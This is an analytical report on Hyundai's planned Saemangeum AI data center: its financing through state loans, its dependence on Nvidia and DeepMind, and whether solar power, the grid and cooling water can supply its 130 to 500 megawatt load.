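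Hyundai seems to plan on relying partly on other companies after 2030 too. 송 reports that the group is talking to global companies about connecting the data center to outside clouds. If the connection works in both directions, Hyundai could own enough GPUs for its everyday work and rent more for a few weeks when it trains a large model. This is probably the best arrangement for a company with uncertain demand, but it saves money only if Hyundai sizes its own center for an ordinary week rather than its busiest one.

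### Nvidia and Google DeepMind

Hyundai says the data center will help it bring key technology in-house. Owning the GPUs would make the group less dependent on cloud companies but no less dependent on Nvidia, which would also provide its simulation software and on-board computers. Moving to another company's chips takes time and money because engineers write much of their training code for Nvidia's programming tools.

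A renter can switch chip suppliers more easily. GPUTable also lists chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, including the MI355X at $4.50 an hour, and a customer can try them for a month. If Hyundai buys 20,000 Nvidia GPUs on credit, it will have a strong reason to stay with Nvidia until it repays the loans.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports the project. In June, he called Saemangeum Korea's "AI Valley" and argued that the country needs to build AI factories if it wants to make robots, 양 reports. He may be right, but Nvidia earns money from every GPU in such a factory, whether or not Hyundai uses it fully.

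Hyundai may also depend on Google DeepMind for the AI itself, through Boston Dynamics' work with the lab. If DeepMind trains the general model on Google's computers and Boston Dynamics only adapts it for Atlas, the most expensive part of the training happens outside Hyundai. Hyundai would do the smaller remaining part at Saemangeum and would need Google's permission to keep using the resulting model.

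The partnership can still benefit Hyundai. Boston Dynamics gets a capable model years before Saemangeum opens, and can learn from it what a robot model has to do. Hyundai may also intend to replace DeepMind's model with its own later. Neither company has published the terms, so it is unclear whether Hyundai can use the data from Atlas to train that replacement. If it can't, the GPUs will do little to make Hyundai independent in robotics.

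Hyundai's claim to "independence" is stronger for driving, where its own companies are developing the model, though the word is too strong. Owning a large computer would let the group decide which data it trains that model on, how often it trains it and who sees the result.

### What public lending shifts to taxpayers

In April, the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) named Saemangeum one of the National Growth Fund's "megaprojects". The loans for the building are not yet settled, but the fund plans to put more than 10 trillion won into AI-related industries in 2027, according to The Korea Herald, so it would have enough money to make them.

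도 lists HMG AI Factory's loans as 1 trillion won from the state's Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and 763.3 billion won from private lenders. Including its 216 billion won in equity, the state provides 55 percent of the total financing.

The Korea Development Bank raises the money by selling bonds, so it does not come directly from taxes. The state guarantees these bonds, as 류 (2026) explains in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*. For 2027, the bank wants to issue up to 18 trillion won of them, with terms of up to 19 years and a guarantee on both principal and interest. Parliament must approve the plan. Taxpayers lose nothing if borrowers like HMG AI Factory repay, but if too many do not, the state has to pay the bondholders.

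How much taxpayers could lose depends on who gets repaid first. Suppose HMG AI Factory fails when it still owes 1.5 trillion won and can sell its GPUs for 1 trillion. The shareholders lose everything, including the state's 216 billion won, and the lenders lose 500 billion. If public and private lenders share that loss in proportion to their loans, the state loses about 280 billion on its loans, which brings its total loss to about 500 billion. If the private lenders are repaid first, the state bears the entire 500 billion lending loss, and its total loss is about 720 billion.

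The ranking of the loans to HMG AI Factory is not public. In April, the Financial Services Commission said that public money would be subordinated in high-risk projects, absorbing losses before private money does. The commission was describing investments, so the rule may apply to the state's shares and not to its loans.

The leases matter even more than the ranking. If Hyundai Motor and Kia commit to paying for the GPUs until the loans are repaid, the lenders are relying on two large carmakers and the risk to taxpayers is small. But it is then unclear why companies that could borrow on their own need a public loan. If the carmakers can cancel after a year or two, the state has taken on much of the risk that the GPUs lose value faster than planned. Public support is easier to justify as low-cost regional policy in the first case, and as a risky investment in Korean AI in the second.

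The loans have low interest rates, but this matters little to the choice between owning and renting. A rate one percentage point lower saves HMG AI Factory about 17.6 billion won in the first year, which is around $660 per GPU, or 3 percent of the yearly cost in the example. Hyundai probably benefits more from the state providing over half of the money, because the group can then buy GPUs with little of its own cash.

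The fund's annual target also gave it a reason to approve a large project in November. This round brought the year's approvals to 28.3 trillion won against a target of 30 trillion, according to 도. A source in the financial industry told 류 that how quickly the money leads to investment matters more than the amount approved. By that standard, the package will succeed only when HMG AI Factory has bought the GPUs and Hyundai's engineers are using them.

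### Hyundai's earnings and its investors

Hyundai could afford the data center without state support. Hyundai Motor and Kia together reported an operating profit of roughly 20 trillion won in 2025. The data center would cost 5.8 trillion won, a little over a quarter of that profit, spread over several years.

But profits are under pressure. The outlet that published 남's October article reported the same day that Hyundai Motor and Kia did not expect their profitability to recover in the fourth quarter of 2026 and were hoping for a rebound in 2027. It also reported that AutoEver's profitability slowed in the third quarter despite higher sales. The data center also has to compete with much larger plans. *새만금 9조·영남권 42조…현대차, 서남-동남권 잇는 '첨단산업 지도' 그린다* (김, 2026) describes 42 trillion won of investment in the southeast, mainly in future cars and aerospace. In a weak year, Hyundai can postpone a planned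 cash purchase but not the interest on a loan.

Faisal questions the borrowing in the plan because he expects the arrival of new chip generations each year to test whether buying hardware with debt makes economic sense. The example partly supports him. A loan that Hyundai repays within four years is fairly safe even if rents fall by a quarter each year, but an eight-year loan would outlast the useful life of the chips.

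The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 could make private lenders more careful about such loans, and they might ask for faster repayment, for instance. It has not stopped this loan, since the commission announced the private lenders' share of the package on 29 November, after most of the fall. The building's lenders have yet to decide, and they will have to judge how much AI computing Hyundai will need in the 2030s.

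Hyundai's shareholders do not all have the same interest in the project. Hyundai Motor and Kia gain from low leasing fees, while AutoEver's outside shareholders gain from high ones, because AutoEver earns money only if HMG AI Factory makes a profit. The state fund also gains from high fees, since with 49 percent of the equity it would get nearly half of any profit but none of the carmakers' savings. Hyundai's affiliates control HMG AI Factory and are also its main customers, so they have an obvious reason to keep the fees low.

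Investors can't judge the project properly until Hyundai publishes the leasing fee and the length of the leases. At a fee near $3 an hour, HMG AI Factory would barely cover its costs, even with its GPUs busy 90 percent of the time. A fee near the November market price would make it very profitable, but Hyundai Motor and Kia would then save little by owning their GPUs through another company.

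## Whether the site can get enough electricity

The power supply for the Saemangeum data center is still unsettled. Hyundai chose the site partly for its renewable energy, but it has not published how much electricity the data center will use or where all of it will come from. The only official figure, 500 megawatts, is inconsistent with the rest of the plan.

### 500 megawatts for 50,000 GPUs

In August, IT chief Jin Eun-sook said Hyundai had picked a "500MW" site for the data center. 설's headline applies the number to the data center itself. Jin did not break the figure down, but Nvidia's product data allow a rough check.

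1. Nvidia sells its Blackwell GPUs in ready-made racks. The best known, the GB200 NVL72, contains 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, and some server makers list up to 132.
2. 50,000 GPUs fill about 694 racks, which together draw 83 to 92 megawatts.
3. Storage and network equipment outside the racks could add up to a tenth.
4. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 30 percent in a modern data center.

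The total is 100 megawatts at the low end (83 × 1.2) and about 130 at the high end (92 × 1.1 × 1.3). The cost example's figure of 2 kilowatts per GPU matches the low end. The result is similar with Nvidia's smaller DGX B200 server, which has eight GPUs and draws at most 14.3 kilowatts, so 50,000 GPUs would need 89 megawatts before cooling.

The 20,000 GPUs announced in the November package would need 40 to 50 megawatts, about a quarter of Hyundai's figure.

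Newer chips could explain part of the gap. In 2025 Nvidia announced a rack for 2027 that would draw 600 kilowatts with 144 large GPU packages, or more than 4 kilowatts per package. If Hyundai installed 50,000 of these packages, the building would need roughly 250 to 300 megawatts including cooling, still well short of 500. They would also cost far more than the Blackwells in the budget.

Hyundai may also be leaving room to expand. If both floors of the approved building are the same size, it would cover about 51,000 square meters, a third of the plot the Saemangeum agency describes. Transformers and cooling equipment have to go on part of the remaining land, but a second building might fit.

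The first building could not easily use 500 megawatts, because it would have to draw 4.9 kilowatts per square meter of floor. The American developer Crusoe planned about 3.2 for its campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest AI sites, with 1.2 gigawatts in roughly 370,000 square meters. At 130 megawatts, Hyundai's building would need only 1.3. A 500-megawatt data center would also be too expensive for the budget. At $10 million per megawatt, it would cost $5 billion before GPUs, more than the entire 5.8 trillion won.

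The 500-megawatt figure could also cover more than the data center. The hydrogen plant is to draw 200 megawatts and the GPUs 130, for a total of 330, and the robot factory and later additions would add to that. Jin was speaking about a site for the data center, though, so this reading is a guess. The most likely explanation is that 500 megawatts is the maximum the site might one day use.

Hyundai needs to clarify whether the data center will draw 130 or 500 megawatts, because the two loads require different connections. Under the supply terms of the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled company that runs the grid, a user of up to 400 megawatts normally connects at 154 kilovolts. A larger user needs 345 kilovolts, the voltage of the main long-distance lines. A 130-megawatt data center is a big customer for a regional substation, while a 500-megawatt one may need its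 own substation.

### What the solar plants would produce

A solar plant rated at 200 megawatts reaches that output only in strong sunshine. Its capacity factor is its average output as a share of the maximum. Korean developers usually count on the equivalent of about 3.6 hours of full output a day, and 3.6 ÷ 24 is 15 percent. The yearly energy is then:

energy = maximum output × capacity factor × 8,760 hours

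The solar company that Hyundai founded in September would generate 200 MW × 0.15 × 8,760 h, or about 0.26 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. A sunnier or cloudier year would change this by perhaps a tenth, too little to affect the comparison.

| | Average power (MW) | Energy per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | | |
| Solar company founded in September, 200 MW | 30 | 0.26 |
| Hyundai's solar target for 2035, 1 GW | 150 | 1.3 |
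| All planned renewables, 1.8 GW | 270 | 2.4 |
| **Demand** | | |
| First 20,000 GPUs | 50 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, high estimate | 130 | 1.1 |
| A constant 500 MW | 500 | 4.4 |

The first solar company would produce about 60 percent of what the first 20,000 GPUs use in a year, and less than a quarter of what 50,000 would use. Hyundai's target of a gigawatt would in theory cover all 50,000, but the target date is five years after the data center opens. To match a constant 500 megawatts, the group would need 3.3 gigawatts of solar power on about 33 square kilometers, or 8 percent of Saemangeum.

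In November, the province promised to support 1.8 gigawatts of Hyundai renewable energy projects, nearly twice the solar target that Hyundai announced in February. The province did not give a date or say how much of it would be wind. Offshore wind has a capacity factor of around 30 percent, so if 0.8 gigawatts were wind and the rest solar, the projects would generate about 3.4 terawatt-hours a year, which is still not enough to supply a 500-megawatt data center.

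It is also unclear whether the data center will get this electricity. In February Hyundai Motor Group said its solar plants would provide "reliable, predictable baseload power" for data and other energy-intensive operations. But the Saemangeum agency's August plan assigned the solar power to the hydrogen plant. Under that plan, the state will make room for the panels, which don't fit on Hyundai's own plots, by turning some of Saemangeum's farmland into energy land.

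Running at full power around the clock, the hydrogen plant would need 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole gigawatt of solar would produce. Together, the plant and the data center would need roughly 2.9 terawatt-hours a year, even with the smaller GPU load.

### Nights and winter

"Baseload" is the wrong word for solar power. Engineers use it for supply that runs day and night, such as a nuclear plant.

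To generate as much solar electricity in a year as a 130-megawatt data center uses, Hyundai would need about 870 megawatts of panels. Around noon on a clear day, the panels could produce five times what the data center uses, but after sunset they would produce nothing. The data center would still depend on some other source for most of the hours in the year.

Batteries can power the data center through a night, but they are expensive. In December the panels produce little or nothing for about 16 hours a day, so the data center would need 130 MW × 16 h, or 2.1 gigawatt-hours, of storage. At roughly $200 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $400 million, a tenth of the data center's budget.

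Supplying the data center is harder in winter. If the capacity factor dropped to 11 percent in December, the same panels would average only about 96 megawatts, leaving the data center 34 megawatts short. Over the month, the shortfall would total 25 gigawatt-hours, twelve times what the battery holds. Hyundai would never recover the cost of a battery it charged only once a year for a bad December.

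Hydrogen can be stored for months, so Hyundai could in principle make it in spring and generate power from it in winter, but most of the energy would be lost. An electrolyzer stores roughly two thirds of the electricity's energy in hydrogen, and a fuel cell or turbine turns about half of that back into electricity. To get 25 gigawatt-hours in December, Hyundai would have to put in about 75. The February plan does mention generating power from hydrogen, but to supply the hydrogen city rather than the data center.

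The hydrogen plant could help more by switching off when power is scarce. An electrolyzer with a polymer membrane can change its output within seconds, so the plant could run on the midday solar surplus and leave evening power to the data center. But if it ran only on its share of the solar power, the trillion-won plant would sit idle most of the time and its hydrogen would be expensive.

Hyundai would lose money by stopping its GPUs every evening when solar output ends, even if the daytime power were free. In the cost example, the purchase price comes to about $1.83 for every hour of a GPU's five-year life, and the electricity to about 26 cents. Pausing the GPUs for a few hours a year, when the grid is close to its limit, would cost little, because a training run can save its state and continue later.

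That leaves the grid as the practical way to cover nights and winter. Hyundai could sell its surplus at noon and buy power after dark, but its panels will produce the most power when it is worth the least. In *Korea's Electric Power Policy and Grid Modernization* (Shin, 2026), an energy ministry official reports that solar power's share of midday supply had exceeded 50 percent for the first time. In April 2026 the government made electricity cheaper during the day and more expensive in the evening. The government also wants to close 60 coal plants by 2040, which now help supply the country at night.

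Hyundai can still call the data center renewable. The group has joined RE100, an international pledge by companies to use only renewable electricity, which compares purchases with consumption over a whole year. A company can therefore meet the pledge while running on gas and nuclear power every night. The pledge is a reasonable way to pay for more solar plants, but meeting it doesn't show whether the data center will have power at 8 p.m. in January.

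### The case for using power where it is made

The best argument for Saemangeum is that a data center there can use solar power near where it is generated, even if it also needs other sources. South Korea's southwest has more potential for renewable energy than any other region, but the area around Seoul uses the most electricity. The lines between them are congested, and many new solar plants in the southwest can't connect at all. A large user next to the panels can take power that would otherwise have to travel 200 kilometers or go to waste. Each megawatt that Hyundai uses at noon also leaves room on the lines for power from another plant.

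The government has adopted this idea as policy. One of Shin's three directions for the energy system is a grid in which regions produce, store and use their own power. The ministry has also taken back 7.9 gigawatts of unused grid capacity and given it to others. Saemangeum would need local customers for its power because, according to the province, the state now wants 10 gigawatts of renewables there instead of 7. In sunny hours, their output could be dozens of times what Hyundai's GPUs use.

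The argument is weaker after dark, when a data center in Gunsan needs power from elsewhere, just as one in Seoul does. The Gunsan site still has the advantage of not adding to the load on the lines into the capital, but it needs a grid connection big enough to supply its full load at night.

The province wants to make Saemangeum an "RE100 industrial complex", where factories would run on renewable power. On 8 September it brought together ten organizations, including Hyundai and KEPCO, to prepare a bid for the government's first such site. Hyundai is to share its expected demand and help find ways to meet it, including any exceptions to the rules that would be needed (김, 2026, *전북도, 새만금 RE100 산업거점 조성 속도낸다*). KEPCO is to help with the grid. The group planned to meet monthly to work out power sources, grid capacity and financing.

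This work is useful, and it brings the customer and the grid company together. It also shows that planning was still at an early stage. A little over six months after Hyundai signed its memorandum, and about six months before construction was due to start, the partners were still looking for what the province called a "practical" way to supply the power.

### The grid impact assessment

Before it can get 130 megawatts from KEPCO, a company generally has to go through a grid impact assessment, which applies to users of 10 megawatts or more. The assessment examines at the planning stage how a project would affect the surrounding grid. The energy ministry began testing it in August 2024 and put detailed rules into force on 16 November 2026.

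The assessment awards up to 100 points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Spare power supply in the area | 25 |
| How hard it would be to secure more | 20 |
| Measures to limit the effect on supply | 10 |
| The region's electricity self-sufficiency | 10 |
| Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Fit with power policy | 10 |
| Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Stability of the project | 5 |

A project normally needs a score of 70 to pass, and it must also keep the voltage within limits, whatever its score. In November the ministry raised the pass mark to 75 for data centers in the capital area, because they use a lot of power at all hours and too many developers want to build them near Seoul. The new mark also applies to projects that were already waiting for an assessment result.

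The data center industry says it is unfair to hold one type of business to a stricter standard. It has a point, since a chip factory also runs day and night and can use far more power. The ministry could answer that a data center is easier to put somewhere else. That is true of Hyundai's, because training a driving model takes weeks and a few milliseconds of delay don't matter, but less true of one that handles card payments. The companies that had already applied have a stronger complaint, because they chose their sites under the old rule.

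The change helps Hyundai slightly. Saemangeum keeps the lower pass mark, and projects can earn extra points: 5 for providing a site outside the capital area, 5 if a special law supports the project, and up to 15 for spreading demand more evenly across the country. A project that got all 25 would need only 45 of the regular 100 points. Hyundai should also score well on national policy, because the government has a large political stake in the plan.

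The 45 points for spare supply are the difficult part, and they depend on the local grid and on whether Hyundai asks for 130 or 500 megawatts. Assessments during the trial period covered 64 data center projects outside the capital area, totaling 7 gigawatts, or an average of about 109 megawatts each. A 130-megawatt project would be close to that average, but a 500-megawatt one would be among the hardest to accommodate. Hyundai could earn some of the 10 points for limiting its effect on the grid by installing batteries or agreeing to pause training when power is short.

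Hyundai does not appear to have announced whether it has applied or passed. Passing would let it connect, but KEPCO would still have to build any missing lines and transformers.

### Forecasts of a shortage

Doubters can point to two large numbers from July 2026. Both are about much more than Hyundai's data center.

Samsung and SK hynix plan four memory chip factories near Gwangju, in the southwest. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the region's peak demand to rise from 11.8 to 19.1 gigawatts once these factories and the planned AI data centers are complete. On current plans, the power plants the region can rely on in 2030 would supply only 16.8 gigawatts, leaving a gap of 2.3 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

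The consultancy attributes the shortfall more to power lines than to power plants. To close the gap with solar power alone, the region would have to add 19.5 gigawatts in five years, or 3.9 gigawatts a year, compared with the 0.68 gigawatts it added in 2025. If 19.5 gigawatts of panels replace 2.3 gigawatts of dependable supply, each gigawatt of solar counts for only about 0.12 gigawatts when demand peaks.

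Hyundai's data center would need 130 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the expected 7.3-gigawatt increase in demand. The chip complex is expected to account for 6.3 gigawatts of that increase. If Hyundai's site needed 500 megawatts, however, its demand would equal more than a fifth of the gap.

The forecast also depends on all the chip factories running by 2030, which seems early for factories announced in June 2026. KEPCO plans to supply them in two stages of about 3 gigawatts each. If only the first stage were in use by 2030, peak demand would be around 15.8 gigawatts, a gigawatt less than the supply. The shortage would then come later, when Hyundai might want to expand.

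Wood Mackenzie thinks the most realistic remedy is to keep the Hanbit nuclear plant, on the coast south of Saemangeum, running longer. Ten more years would preserve about 2 gigawatts. The firm also suggests building more gas plants and new transmission lines to bring surplus nuclear power from the southeast. Batteries would help, but it thinks investors have too little incentive to build them, because batteries can earn money only through a central contract market. Still, Shin reports that bids to provide the grid with battery storage rose from 68 megawatts in early 2025 to 1,196 a year later, though a bid does not guarantee that a battery will be built.

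The larger number comes from Jeong Yong-hoon, a professor of nuclear engineering at KAIST, a leading science university. He estimated that new chip factories and AI data centers would need 39.7 gigawatts, or 348 terawatt-hours a year, equal to 58 percent of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025 (박, 2026, *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급*).

Jeong's figure covers the chip complexes in the southwest and in Yongin, south of Seoul, and AI data centers nationwide. If the chip complexes need what KEPCO estimates, 15 gigawatts for Yongin and 6.3 for the southwest, the data centers would account for the remaining 18.4. Hyundai's 1.1 terawatt-hours would be 0.3 percent of Jeong's total, and even a constant 500 megawatts would be only 1.3 percent.

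The total is also a maximum. Demand of 39.7 gigawatts adds up to 348 terawatt-hours a year only if companies build everything they have announced and every factory and data center runs at full power all year. Saemangeum's history is a good reason to doubt that companies will build everything. Jeong presented the estimate at a forum held by an opposition lawmaker, under a title that called the government's chip plan for the region a fiction.

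His argument about timing is more convincing than the total. He said a reactor started now would be ready between 2032 and 2035, and gas plants have to wait for turbines, which are in short supply worldwide. Saemangeum's electricity in early 2030 will therefore come mostly from existing plants, along with solar panels and batteries, which companies can build faster. That should be enough for Hyundai's first 50 megawatts, but if the group wants ten times as much, it will have to compete with the chip factories for electricity.

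### The west-coast line

The government is also building the "west-coast energy highway," a set of undersea cables to carry power from this southwestern region to the area around Seoul. The cables use high-voltage direct current, which loses less power than alternating current over long distances under water. A converter station at each end connects them to the normal grid.

The first stage runs from Saemangeum to Seohwaseong, southwest of Seoul, and the government planned it for about 2 gigawatts. The government designed the whole project on the assumption that the southwest would have surplus power, but the chip factories have changed that. 김 reports that, with 6.3 gigawatts of new demand in the region, the government will build the first stage as planned but may change the later ones, depending on its next long-term electricity plan, the twelfth. Wood Mackenzie also expects the region's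 industrial complexes to use much of the region's renewable power in the long run.

The cable could help or hurt Hyundai. At noon, a 2-gigawatt cable can carry only part of what 10 gigawatts of renewables would produce, so there should be plenty left for a data center. In the evening, demand from Seoul would compete for the same scarce power. Direct-current lines can usually run in reverse, which could help Saemangeum on a windless night if Seoul had power to spare.

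If the government shortens the later stages, more power would stay in the southwest, mainly benefiting the chip factories near Gwangju, which are many times larger than Hyundai's center. Solar developers would also have fewer customers within reach at noon and might build less. The first stage alone is probably best for Hyundai, because KEPCO has to strengthen the grid around Saemangeum to feed the cable, and the data center could benefit too.

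### No announced connection

The chip companies have a firmer supply plan. In August the energy ministry signed an agreement with Samsung, SK hynix and others to build grid capacity for the first 3 gigawatts near Gwangju. 황 (2026), in *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*, reports that a new line will connect an existing one to a new substation. KEPCO wanted to finalize plans for the second 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, with another 345-kilovolt line and substation. To avoid delays, it is likely to look first at routes along national roads and rivers.

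Even that is only an agreement, and 황 points out that the date power arrives still depends on permits and on how fast the factories are built. KEPCO intends to adjust its construction to the companies' schedules.

Hyundai appears to have announced no comparable grid connection or electricity contract for its data center, and at the end of October the province still counted power supply among its open tasks. The most concrete piece of infrastructure is the station for floating solar power, for which the agency chose a site in the same industrial complex in July. The station would bring electricity ashore near the data center, but only when the sun shines, and companies still have to build most of the panels.

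A power plan may exist even though none has been announced, because companies often negotiate with KEPCO for months before they publish anything. The 50 megawatts for the first GPUs would be a modest request. The period of about three years between the start of construction and the opening may be enough for a 154-kilovolt connection if the nearest substation has capacity. It would be tight for a new 345-kilovolt line, because those cross many people's land and Korean communities have delayed several of them for years.

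Hyundai could also open the data center with only part of its full electricity load. It already plans to add GPUs in phases, so it could start with a 50-megawatt connection in 2030 and expand it later. The risk is a half-empty building, which made an hour of GPU time so expensive in the worst case of the cost example.

### Cooling water

In Blackwell racks, liquid circulating in a closed loop carries heat away from the chips. The loop uses little water, so the data center's water needs depend on how it releases that heat outside.

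Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, about 0.67 kilowatt-hours per liter. A 130-megawatt data center using only towers would therefore evaporate about 194 cubic meters an hour, or 4,700 a day, as much as 16,000 people use at 300 liters a day each. A 500-megawatt data center would evaporate about 18,000 cubic meters a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, need almost no water, but their fans use more electricity and they work worst on hot summer days.

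The large lake next to the site is partly salty because its sluice gates let in seawater. Salt corrodes ordinary cooling equipment, so Hyundai would have to install special heat exchangers or bring in fresh water. 김 reports that the revised master plan includes measures to secure water for new industries, but does not name a water source for the data center. Hyundai's February announcement does not mention cooling. The choice between cooling towers and dry coolers affects how much power and land the project needs, so the engineers will have to make it during detailed design, before Hyundai orders the equipment.
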